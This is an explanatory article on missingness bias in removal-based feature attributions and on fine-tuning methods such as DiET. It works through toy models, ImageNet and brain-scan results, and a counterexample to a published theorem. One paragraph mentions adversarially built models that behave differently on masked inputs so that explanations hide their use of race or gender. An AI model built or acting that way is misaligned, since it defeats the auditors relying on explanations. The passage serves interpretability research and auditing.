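# Fine-tuning trained models to tolerate feature removal so that their explanations are faithful

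## Why removing features can mislead an explanation

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring or selecting the input features that mattered to it. These features may be the pixels or patches of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a patient's record. Many attribution methods remove a feature by replacing it with a stand-in value, run the model again, and treat the change in output as a sign of how much the feature mattered. But the model usually was not trained on inputs altered in this way. Its output may change because the stand-in, such as a grey square, is unfamiliar, and the explanation then counts that change as evidence of the feature's importance. Since about 2021, several groups have tried to fix this problem by fine-tuning trained models to tolerate feature removal.

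### Explaining a finished model

Post hoc methods explain a trained model without changing it. In an inherently interpretable model, the structure itself explains each prediction. In a linear model, for example, each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) describe the usual trade-off: post hoc methods work on powerful models but may highlight features that carry no information about the label, while interpretable models come with accurate explanations but often predict less well.

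A post hoc explanation should be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model actually relied on, and not by how sensible it looks. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which looked absurd but revealed a fault. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to use message headers. An explanation that highlighted theological words would have looked more sensible but hidden this.

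Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only a complete description of a model is completely faithful, so they ask only for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input. This depends heavily on which inputs count as near. Removal-based methods use copies of the input with pieces missing.

### How occlusion, LIME and SHAP query the model

A classifier is a function of all its features, so nobody can simply withhold one. Something has to fill the gap. Write the input as x, with d features, and let the mask m be a vector of d ones and zeros that marks each feature as kept (1) or removed (0). The model then receives

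x_m = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q,

where ⊙ multiplies element by element and q holds the stand-in values, drawn from a replacement distribution Q. If every removed pixel turns the same grey, Q puts all its probability on that one value. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that follow this pattern and differ in three choices: how they remove features, which model output they watch, and how they boil the results down to scores.

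Occlusion is the simplest way to remove features. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This gave a reasonable answer for a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but not the ball.

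LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many regions at once. It divides the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) and randomly generates masks that select which ones to keep. For each mask, it greys out the other superpixels and runs the model on the result. It then fits a sparse linear model that predicts the outputs from which superpixels were kept, giving more weight to masks that leave the image closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score.

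SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players who jointly produce the output and give each one its Shapley value, an average of what it adds to every possible subset S of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) stands for the model's output when it has only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so they define v(S) as the expected output given the features in S. Computing this expectation exactly is hard, so the common implementation, KernelSHAP, replaces the removed features with values drawn from the data, as though they were independent of the features in S.

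The factorial weights in the Shapley formula give each subset size from 0 to d − 1 the same total weight, 1/d, even though there are many more subsets of middling size than very small or very large ones. About half of a Shapley value therefore comes from comparisons in which most of the input is missing. LIME likewise draws the number of kept superpixels uniformly, so its typical query is a heavily greyed image. Both methods mostly query the model on inputs far from its training data.

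Bhalla and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Suppose it ignores the sky. Painting the sky a uniform colour to check this may create an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change drastically, even though the sky played no part in the original prediction.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

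The same operation serves to grade explanations. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two common measures, both of which compare the model's confidence before and after removal. Let ŷ be the class that the model predicts for the intact input, f(x)_ŷ its confidence in that class, and m a mask that keeps only the features an explanation selects. Then

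Sufficiency = f(x)_ŷ − f(x_m)_ŷ

Comprehensiveness = f(x)_ŷ − f(x_(1−m))_ŷ

Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only the selected features remain. A low value is good because it means those features are enough to sustain the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when only the selected features are removed, and a high value is good. An explanation that selects everything would be trivially sufficient, so Hase and colleagues fix the size of the selection and average over several sizes. For text, they keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words to measure sufficiency and remove the same shares to measure comprehensiveness.

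### A three-feature example

A model small enough to compute by hand makes the failure visible. Three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each take the value −1 or 1, and the model's probability for class 1 is

f(x) = sigmoid(3x₁ + 6(1 − x₃²)), with sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

On real data x₃² always equals 1, so the second term is always zero. The model's real predictions depend on x₁ alone: 0.953 when x₁ is 1, and 0.047 when it is −1. Now take the input (−1, 1, 1), and let removal set a feature to 0. (The table rounds after computing the changes.)

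| Feature removed | What the model receives | Sum inside the sigmoid | Output | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 1, 1) | −3 | 0.047 | |
| x₁ | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| x₂ | (−1, 0, 1) | −3 | 0.047 | 0 |
| x₃ | (−1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 |

Feature x₃ never affects a prediction on real data, yet it ranks first, with twice the score of the only feature that does. This happens because setting x₃ to 0 activates a term that contributes nothing on any real input.

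A more elaborate summary of the same queries does not help. The Shapley values with this stand-in are −0.249 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and −0.701 for x₃. An unweighted LIME-style linear fit over all eight masks has exactly the same coefficients. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also miss the error, because they contain the same mistake as the explanation and so agree with it. The model predicts class 0 here, with confidence 0.953. If an explanation selects x₁ alone, the model receives (−1, 0, 0) and its confidence drops to 0.047, which gives a sufficiency of 0.905. Selecting x₃ alone gives a better sufficiency, 0.453. Comprehensiveness is also better for x₃, at 0.905 compared with 0.453 for x₁.

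One might object that the explanation is faithful, since the model does contain the term 6(1 − x₃²) and its output does jump when x₃ becomes 0. Hase and colleagues take this objection seriously. They argue that, for a single trained model, confidence clearly fell because somebody replaced the features, even if a different model trained on such inputs would have behaved differently. They oppose out-of-distribution stand-ins for another reason, which is that people expect an explanation to convey how the model learned from its data to treat features as evidence. On inputs outside the training data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to ask about, such as the random starting weights.

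One example is a language model that classifies the sentiment of single words. Removing the only word leaves just a mask token, the placeholder for a missing word. This placeholder never occurred in the training data, yet the importance of every word in the dictionary depends on the model's output for it.

The three-feature model has the same defect. If c denotes the weight 6 and training adjusts it by gradient descent on the usual log loss, the gradient with respect to c is (f(x) − y)(1 − x₃²), where y is the label. This is zero for every real example, so without weight decay c stays at its random initial value. Had c started at −6, the model would have made the same predictions on all real data but received the opposite explanation, because removing x₃ would have moved the output by only 0.047 and x₁ would have ranked first.

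The choice of Q also matters. If removal replaced x₃ with a value from real data, −1 or 1, the output would not change and the ranking would be right, because both values leave the second term at zero. But in an image, pixels drawn independently of their neighbours would look as strange as a black square.

### A ResNet-50 with patches missing

A toy model can show only that this failure is possible, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured it in a real model in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They coined the term "missingness bias" for the systematic error caused by the stand-in values rather than by the loss of information. They mainly studied a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They divided each of 10,000 validation images into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out more and more of the patches, and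 tracked the model's predictions.

When half of each image was blacked out at random, the predictions clustered in a few classes unrelated to the photographs: crossword puzzle, maze and carton. The crossword predictions are understandable, since a photograph with scattered black squares looks a bit like a crossword. A picture of a flatworm was classified as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

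Some predictions should change when half the image is gone, so Jain and colleagues also varied the order of removal. They ranked the patches by saliency, a rough measure of relevance taken from a standard ResNet-50, and blacked out the least salient first. Predictions still flipped rapidly. A few of the low-ranked patches may have held useful evidence, but that is unlikely to explain the whole effect, given the new labels. A network that had merely lost some evidence might confuse one breed of dog with another, but it should not mistake a dog for a carton. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, to score how closely each new label was related to the old one. With a quarter of the image masked, the new labels were already largely unrelated to the original.

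Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour per pixel gave results closely similar to those with black, so the colour black was not the cause either. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but did not remove it, and a blurred patch still reveals some of what it is supposed to hide. Smaller and older convolutional networks showed the same pattern, as did a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. The effect was weaker with very large patches. All these networks use designs from 2016 or earlier, and for the main models Jain and colleagues varied the training images only with random crops and flips. Training on images with pasted or erased patches may well make a network less sensitive to patch removal.

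The more damaging result for explanations came when Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight stand-in colours (every combination of red, green and blue fully on or fully off) and compared the top-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. If LIME recovered what the network relied on, the colour should hardly matter. But for the ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches agreed little more than randomly chosen patches would.

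They then tested LIME with the top-k test, which removes the k highest-ranked patches and counts how many predictions stay the same. Predictions should change sooner with a good explanation than with a bad one. They removed patches from the ResNet-50's inputs according to four rankings: its own LIME explanation, that of an identical network trained from another random seed, that of a network with a different architecture, and a random one. All four changed its predictions at roughly the same rate.

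The top-k result is evidence against the usual way of checking explanations, but it doesn't prove that the network's own explanation was worthless. The test blacks out patches as well, and if black patches flip predictions wherever they fall, even a perfect explanation would fail it along with the rest. After Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on masked images, the same test did separate the network's own explanation from the others. The disagreement between colours is stronger evidence against the explanations themselves, because it involves no second round of removal.

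### A tumour that turns healthy

In medicine, the wrong prediction can be a plausible one, which makes it less obvious than a flatworm classified as a crossword puzzle. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a fine-tuned vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) correctly classifies as "tumor". The model gives the same answer when it receives only a subset of the relevant regions. But setting irrelevant regions to zero, with the tumour still visible, changes the prediction to "healthy". An attribution method that relied on this prediction would wrongly treat the zeroed regions as evidence for a tumour.

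Sridhar and colleagues also measure the bias over a whole dataset, since a single scan could be a fluke. They compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and clean inputs, and express the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the class frequencies match. On the brain scans, masking shifted the predictions towards "healthy".

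This measure may overstate the bias, because random masking sometimes hides the tumour itself, and "healthy" is then a fair reading of what is left. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by leaving the central patches unmasked, where a tumour is most likely to lie, and the shift toward "healthy" persisted. The measure also does not detect errors that cancel out, for instance when as many scans flip from "tumor" to "healthy" as flip the other way. Still, the case extends the concern beyond convolutional networks and puzzle-like labels to a newer architecture and a setting where a doctor might act on the explanation.

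An adversary can also create this problem deliberately. Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which an adversary builds a model that behaves differently on real and masked inputs, so that its explanations hide its use of attributes such as race or gender. The three-feature model already contains the kind of term this requires, one that takes effect only when a feature is removed.

Researchers have tried three approaches. The first is to fine-tune the model so that its output stays the same when irrelevant features are removed. The second is to leave the network's weights unchanged and correct either the removal, for instance by dropping image patches from a vision transformer's input altogether, or the output, as Sridhar and colleagues do with a small linear adjustment called MCal. The third is to build an interpretable model from the start, so that its structure provides the explanation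 for each prediction.

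## Tuning a model to ignore irrelevant features: Distractor Erasure Tuning

Bhalla and colleagues start from the premise that a feature can help a model predict the label only if it carries information about the label. An attribution that highlights an uninformative patch of sky must therefore be wrong. They blame this error on the model's sensitivity to feature removal, not on the attribution method.

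They see two ways to handle a camel photo whose sky has been painted over. One is to fill the sky with something natural, so that the picture still looks like a photograph. This takes a large generative model, which may have its own biases and is also hard to interpret. The other is to change the classifier so that it no longer reacts to the loss of the sky. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), does this by training an existing network further.

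Nobody knows in advance which pixels are irrelevant. A trustworthy attribution would reveal them, but the tuning is meant to make such attributions possible in the first place. DiET therefore alternates between using the current model to find irrelevant pixels and training the model to tolerate their removal.

The tuned model should tolerate large changes, but only to features that don't matter. Its output should stay the same when the sky is removed but still change when the camel is. Robustness usually means that small changes to any feature barely affect the output. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) instead studies how much an attribution can change when someone perturbs the input or the model. It derives upper bounds on this change and shows that attributions become more stable if the model's Lipschitz regularity improves, meaning that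 its output changes less steeply with its input. But a stable attribution can still be wrong if the model reacts to the stand-in for a removed feature in the same misleading way each time.

### The smallest mask that preserves the output

For Bhalla and colleagues, an explanation is the smallest set of features that preserves the model's output:

m(f, x, Q) = argmin_m ‖m‖₀ such that E_{q∼Q} ‖f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ε

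Here ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask, so argmin picks the mask that keeps the fewest features. The output f(x) is the full list of class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two such lists, giving a total of at most 2. E averages over replacement values q drawn from the distribution Q, and ε is the tolerance. If a two-class model's confidence in one class falls from 0.90 to 0.85, its confidence in the other rises by 0.05, so the difference is 0.10.

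An unsuitable Q makes the mask larger, because removing even a few irrelevant features moves the output and the mask has to keep them. This happens in the three-feature model, f(x) = sigmoid(3x₁ + 6(1 − x₃²)), where removal sets a feature to 0. With ε = 0, the smallest mask keeps both x₁ and x₃, although x₁ alone determines the prediction on every real input.

One could search for the Q that gives the smallest masks, but that means searching over all distributions in d dimensions, and for a fragile model there may be no good one. Bhalla and colleagues turn the problem around: they fix Q and look for models that suit it. A model belongs to the Q-robust class if no other replacement distribution gives smaller masks on average over the data:

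Q = argmin_{Q′} E_x ‖m(f, x, Q′)‖₀

### Signal and distractor

To judge whether a mask is right, they need a ground truth. They define it through the data, with a mask m(x) for every input that splits it into signal and distractor under three conditions:

1. The signal is as informative about the label as the whole input: p(y | x ⊙ m(x)) = p(y | x).
2. The distractor carries no information about the label: p(y | x ⊙ (1 − m(x))) = p(y).
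3. No smaller mask meets both conditions.

Sand therefore counts as signal if camels usually stand on sand and cows do not. Such a mask always exists, because one that keeps everything trivially meets the first two conditions, but it may be useless. The first version of the paper, *Verifiable Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023), called the method Verifiability Tuning. It acknowledges that feature attribution is inapplicable when the whole input is signal.

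This ground truth describes the data, not the model. If a classifier recognises camels only by their humps and ignores the sand, a faithful explanation of it would miss part of the signal. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this mismatch by assuming a Bayes-optimal predictor, which outputs the true probabilities p(y | x) and so responds to every informative part of the input. They expect highly accurate models to come close to this. But a network can be very accurate and still ignore a weak clue, and a faithful explanation of it would then differ from the ground truth.

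They also need the signal to be non-redundant, which means that the smallest mask that meets condition 1 is also the smallest mask that meets both conditions. Suppose a picture shows two camels, either of which is enough to determine the label. A mask that keeps only one camel meets condition 1 but violates condition 2, because the other camel is in the distractor. The ground truth therefore has to include both camels, but a search for the smallest mask that preserves the output would keep only one. Few photographs are likely to have a non-redundant signal, since a camel's head and its hump can each be enough to identify it.

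### Theorem 1 and its proof

Bhalla and colleagues claim in Theorem 1 that the smallest-mask attribution recovers the ground-truth mask if the signal is non-redundant and the model is both Bayes-optimal and Q-robust. Their corollary is that the attribution fails for any model that is not Q-robust. These claims are the theoretical case for changing the model.

The proof sets ε to zero. A Bayes-optimal predictor has to be correct only on inputs that occur in the data, so it can output anything on other inputs. The proof uses an ideal replacement distribution, that of the distractors themselves. For example, removing the background of one camel picture would mean pasting in the background of another picture. If the result could occur in the data, the predictor outputs the correct probabilities for it. The smallest mask that preserves the output is then the smallest one that meets condition 1,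 and because the signal is non-redundant, this is the ground-truth mask.

This step assumes that any signal can appear with any distractor. The first version of the paper built this assumption into its definitions. The signal depended on the label, the distractor and the position of the mask were independent of it, and the picture combined them. The later version drops this generative process, but its proof still assumes that recombined pictures could occur in the data. Even with the assumption, the argument covers only the correct mask. A mask that keeps half a camel may produce a picture that never occurs in the data, in which case the predictor's output is arbitrary.

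The last step moves from the ideal distribution to an arbitrary Q. If a Bayes-optimal predictor is also Q-robust, its masks under Q are the sparsest by the definition of the class. The masks under the ideal distribution are also the sparsest, so the proof concludes that the two sets are the same.

But "sparsest" has two meanings here. Under the ideal distribution, the sparsest mask is the smallest one that preserves the output when removed features are replaced with values from that distribution. The definition of the Q-robust class compares average mask sizes across replacement distributions. It implies only that the masks under Q are, on average, no larger than the ideal ones, so they could be much smaller and could cover a different part of the image.

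### A one-pixel counterexample

The following model, which is not from the paper, meets the theorem's conditions and still gets the wrong masks. Suppose that half the pictures show cows and half show camels, with no doubt about any label. The stand-in is a shade of grey that no real pixel matches exactly. The model classifies every real picture correctly and with certainty. For a completely grey image, it outputs "cow". For an image that is grey except for one pixel, it outputs "cow" if that pixel is in the left half and "camel" if it is in the right half, whatever the pixel's colour.

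If we turn a picture of a camel grey except for one pixel of sky in the right half, the model still outputs "camel" with certainty, as it does for the intact picture. That pixel satisfies the constraint even though it shows none of the camel. For a picture of a cow, a mask that keeps no pixels satisfies the constraint, so the masks contain half a pixel on average.

No other replacement distribution can do better than grey, though some may tie with it. With an empty mask, the model receives only the replacement, whatever the picture was, so its output can be preserved for only one of the two classes. Pictures in the other class, half of the total, need at least one pixel each. The model therefore belongs to the Q-robust class. It is also Bayes-optimal, since it is perfect on real data, so Theorem 1 is false as written.

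The corollary fails too. Consider the three-feature model without its second term, f(x) = sigmoid(3x₁), where the labels follow these probabilities and the features are independent, each equally often 1 and −1. If removal sets a feature to 0, the smallest mask keeps only x₁, which is correct for every input. Yet the model is not Q-robust, because using the real input (1, 1, 1) as the stand-in would give smaller masks. The smallest mask would keep no features for inputs with x₁ = 1 and one feature for the rest, so the average would fall from one feature to half a feature. The definition therefore excludes a model whose explanations are perfect, even though it admits the one-pixel model.

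Replacing the Q-robust class with a different condition would repair the theorem. For every mask chosen without looking at the picture, the model's output on the masked picture should equal the probability of the label given only the kept features. Such a model would give cow and camel 50% each when shown one pixel of sky, so the one-pixel model violates the condition. For a model that meets it, preserving the output with ε = 0 is the same as meeting condition 1, and non-redundancy then yields the ground-truth mask. For a Bayes-optimal predictor, the required output is also the v(S) in Lundberg and Lee's Shapley formula.

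Training on many randomly chosen masks pushes a model towards this condition, but Bhalla and colleagues chose not to do this. They argue that earlier methods lost accuracy because the model had to handle many candidate masks, so DiET trains it to handle only the best mask for each input. This may protect accuracy, but it does not constrain the model's behaviour under any other mask, which is what makes the one-pixel model possible. Classifiers trained jointly with a feature selector can fail in the same way, because the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features.

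### The two losses

DiET cannot search for the smallest mask directly. The number of kept features changes in jumps, which gradient descent cannot follow, and the limit ε is a hard constraint. Bhalla and colleagues therefore let the mask values vary continuously while they search, replace the count ‖m‖₀ by the sum ‖m‖₁ (the L1 relaxation), and turn the constraint into a penalty. Write f₀ for the original model, f for the tuned model and x_m for the masked input. The loss for finding a mask is

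L_mask = ‖m(x)‖₁ + λ₁ ‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖₁

The first term favours small masks. The second penalises a mask if the tuned model's output on the masked input differs from its output on the intact one. For training the model, the loss is

L_train = ‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖₁ + λ₂ ‖f₀(x) − f(x)‖₁

The first term is the same difference as before, but now the model has to adapt to the mask. Minimizing this term alone could produce a useless classifier that gives the same output for every image and so never reacts to removal. The second term prevents this by keeping the tuned model's outputs on intact images close to the original model's. Both losses are averages over the training images. Neither uses the true labels, so the tuned model learns to reproduce the original's mistakes along with its correct predictions.

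Bhalla and colleagues set both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to 1. With these weights, the printed formula favors masks too small to cover a digit. The output difference can never exceed 2, so an empty mask has a loss of at most 2, and any mask whose values add up to more than 2 does worse. Yet the method isolated whole digits in their experiments, so the code presumably scales the sparsity term in a way the formula doesn't show, perhaps by averaging over the mask. Their learning rate of 300 for the masks would fit this explanation, because averaging makes the gradient for each mask value tiny.

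The losses don't rule out the one-pixel solution either. A tuned model could agree with the original on every intact image and keep its output the same under every mask. Only the sparsity term would then distinguish between masks, and it is lower for a mask that keeps one pixel than for one that keeps a whole object. If DiET avoids this solution, it does so because of its starting point and because it shrinks the masks gradually. The tests on images with a planted signal suggest that it avoided the solution there, since its masks overlapped the signal far better than random masks would have.

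### Alternating between masks and weights

Finding the masks requires a robust model, and training a robust model requires the masks. DiET handles this by alternating minimisation, which holds one set of variables fixed while it improves the other. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Copy the original model's weights into the tuned model, and give each training image a mask made up entirely of ones.
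2. Hold the weights θ fixed and adjust each mask until its loss stops falling: m ← m − η₁ ∇_m L_mask.
3. Round the masks to ones and zeros, at the sparsity that the schedule sets for this round.
4. Hold the masks fixed and train the model until its loss stops falling: θ ← θ − η₂ ∇_θ L_train.
5. Go back to step 2 with a higher sparsity, for k rounds in all.

The learning rates are η₁ and η₂. The printed pseudocode adds the gradients instead of subtracting them, which would increase both losses. This must be a mistake, since the text describes minimising the losses.

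Rounding matters because a fractional mask only fades a pixel. At a mask value of 0.1, a tenth of the pixel's original value remains in the mixture, and a network may still be able to use it. But rounding everything at once changes the images abruptly and makes the optimisation unstable. Bhalla and colleagues borrow a solution from pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting weights a few at a time. They remove little of each image in early rounds and more in later ones.

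The masks also have a lower resolution than the images. Each mask value covers a block u pixels wide, and DiET enlarges the mask to full size before applying it. Larger blocks make the explanation easier to read because it consists of coherent regions instead of scattered dots.

For Q, Bhalla and colleagues fill all the removed pixels of an image with a single colour, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the dataset's colours. When they evaluate the explanations, they always use the mean colour. This keeps masked images as similar as possible to those the original model was trained on, since it was never trained on masked images.

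Dabkowski and Gal (2017) had already randomised the stand-in when they trained a network to produce masks in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They generated a new random replacement image each time they removed evidence, to keep the network from adapting to one removal scheme, and they report that this greatly improved the masks. In DiET the classifier itself learns during tuning, so it could adapt to a fixed colour in the same way. A random colour makes that harder, but the classifier could still recognise that a region has a uniform colour.

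### The three-feature model after tuning

In the three-feature model, tuning can remove the fault completely. The model is f(x) = sigmoid(3x₁ + c(1 − x₃²)), where c starts at 6, and removed features are replaced with 0. If the search has found the correct mask, which keeps only x₁, the model receives (x₁, 0, 0) and outputs sigmoid(3x₁ + c). Its output for the intact input is sigmoid(3x₁). The two outputs are equal only if c is 0, so gradient descent lowers c until the second term vanishes.

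The masked inputs supply the gradient for c that ordinary training lacked. The other part of the training loss keeps the weight of x₁ at 3, since any other value would change the outputs on intact data. For the input (−1, 1, 1), the scores change as follows:

| Feature removed | Output before tuning | Change | Output after tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.047 | | 0.047 | |
| x₁ | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
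| x₂ | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.047 | 0 |

The score of x₃ falls from 0.905 to 0, and x₁ now ranks first. The Shapley values become −0.453 for x₁ and 0 for the other two features. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are now correct too. Keeping only x₁ used to lower the model's confidence by 0.905 but no longer lowers it, and removing x₃ doesn't lower it either. The model's predictions on real data have not changed.

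All this depends on the search finding the right mask, which it would not do at once with the original model. That model reacts to the loss of either x₁ or x₃, so the smallest mask that leaves its output exactly unchanged keeps both. Training on that mask provides no training signal for c, because with x₃ still present the second term is still zero and the masked output already matches the intact one.

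Even if the mask is forced down to one feature, the search can still keep the wrong one. For the input (−1, 1, 1), keeping x₁ alone moves the original model's output by 0.905, while keeping x₃ alone moves it by 0.453. The search would therefore keep x₃, the irrelevant feature, and c would again receive no gradient from this input. The tuning can work as described only if the search at some point produces masks that keep x₁ and drop x₃. This may be easier with an image, which offers many more intermediate masks than three features do, but the search still relies on the reactions that the tuning is supposed to remove.

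### Obtaining a mask for a new input

DiET optimises a separate mask for each training image. Tuning therefore produces a new classifier and masks for the training images, but no network that could produce a mask for a new image. Bhalla and colleagues do not describe a separate procedure for new images, but they note that minimising their mask loss with a known model gives the attribution for each input. For a new image, one can therefore start with a mask of ones, hold the tuned weights fixed and repeat the mask search, rounding the result if a binary mask is needed. The search requires no label, because the loss compares the model only with itself.

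Each explanation therefore requires a separate optimisation. Earlier methods avoid this by training a network to output masks in a single pass, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that the resulting attributions are less accurate. For tests that need a ranking of pixels, they use the mask values from before rounding, since a binary mask gives every kept pixel the same value.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, which optimises a separate soft mask for each image to preserve a chosen model output. It resembles DiET's mask search but fills the dropped regions with blurred context and generated distractor content instead of a flat colour. Its masks typically become almost binary during optimisation, whereas DiET rounds them on a schedule. SEAMS does not retrain the model to tolerate the fill, so its masks are sufficient only for the composite images it builds.

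*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) instead trains a masking network and a classifier together. Its loss has five equally weighted terms. Two reward correct classification, one on masked images and one on intact images. The other three favour sparse masks, smooth masks, and internal representations that stay the same under masking. The intact-image term plays a similar role to DiET's comparison with the original model, but it rewards correct labels rather than agreement with an earlier network. The resulting classifier may therefore perform well without explaining any earlier model.

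### How mask size and the stand-in affect the results

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET on ResNet-18 classifiers, small convolutional networks that they had pretrained on ImageNet. They varied two of the design choices. To judge each variant, they removed the pixels that its explanation ranked lowest and measured how well the model still performed. If the explanations are good, the model should still perform well after most of the image is removed.

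Bhalla and colleagues compared several mask block sizes on two datasets: Hard MNIST, which has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds with smaller digits as distractors, and CelebA, which has celebrity portraits that they sorted by hair colour. Blocks 8 pixels wide gave the best results. Larger blocks forced the mask to follow coarse outlines, so it removed informative pixels along with the background. Smaller blocks allow more precise masks in principle, but they also did worse, and their explanations are harder for a person to read. The best size probably depends on how large the relevant objects are, so 8 pixels is a sensible starting point only for similar images.

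The choice of stand-in seemed to matter less. Bhalla and colleagues trained models on Hard MNIST with four versions of Q, scaling the spread of the random colours by 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 2, and got fairly consistent results. At the lowest setting nearly every image receives the same colour, so the randomness contributed little in this test. But all four versions fill the removed region with one flat colour near the dataset's average, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model that has learned to ignore flat patches would still react to noise, blur or a pasted background.

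## Tuning a model on randomly masked inputs

A simpler form of tuning than DiET's removes features at random from the training inputs instead of searching for the right mask, so the model learns to handle inputs with missing features. The idea comes from a method for evaluating explanations, which trains new models instead of tuning the one in use.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar replacement pixels. They replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information therefore remained, and most of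 the drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. They then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train five networks from random weights on each altered dataset, and average their test accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the ranking. By this standard, three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking, and often worse, although all three had seemed to work without retraining.

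But ROAR never tests the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their own toy experiment shows that removing the same features can affect the original and retrained models very differently. Each example has 16 features that share strong noise, and four of them also carry a weak signal about the label. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 signal-free features as most important and removed them first. A least-squares model lost accuracy quickly without retraining, but with retraining its accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR, since the ranking was the worst possible.

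The original model did use those 12 features, even though the ranking was the worst possible one for the data. A least-squares fit gives them weight because they help estimate the shared noise, which the model then subtracts from the other four features. Removing the 12 disrupts that subtraction. A retrained model cancels the noise another way, so its accuracy is little evidence of what the original model relied on.

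*GANMEX* (2020) likewise argues that ROAR mostly indicates how well an explanation method finds the dataset's key features, because ROAR measures a series of retrained models. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can grade only large sets of explanations, not individual ones. A variant called EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on masked inputs, but they object that its scores may not reflect the model that does the task either. They instead train the task model itself on masked inputs.

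### What random masks teach

Suppose we draw a mask m for each training input x without looking at x or its label y. Write x_S for the values of the kept features and f(x_m)_y for the probability that the model gives to label y. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss minimises

L(f) = E_(x,y) E_m [ −log f(x_m)_y ]

To find the best possible f, group the training cases by what the model receives. Cases with the same mask and the same kept values look identical to it, so it has to give them all the same output. Within one such group, the average loss is

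−Σ_y p(y | x_S, m) log f(x_m)_y = H( p(· | x_S, m) ) + KL( p(· | x_S, m) ‖ f(x_m) )

The first term on the right is an entropy, which does not depend on the model. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match. The best output is therefore p(y | x_S, m), the share of each label within the group.

Independence removes the m. Since we drew the mask without regard to x or y, we have p(y, x_S | m) = p(y, x_S), and dividing by p(x_S) gives p(y | x_S, m) = p(y | x_S). The minimiser is

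f*(x_m)_y = p(y | x_S)

The best the model can do is report the probability of the label given the remaining features. For an intact input this is p(y | x), the ordinary target of a classifier, so in principle one model can handle both masked and intact inputs. A model that reports these probabilities would also meet the condition needed to repair Bhalla and colleagues' theorem. Jethani and colleagues showed this optimum in 2021, according to Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), who apply it to language models in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*.

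Take two binary features and a balanced binary label. Feature x₁ matches the label 90% of the time, and x₂ is a coin flip. For an input with x₁ = 1, the ideal outputs are:

| Features kept | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.9 |
| x₁ only | 0.9 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 |
| none | 0.5 |

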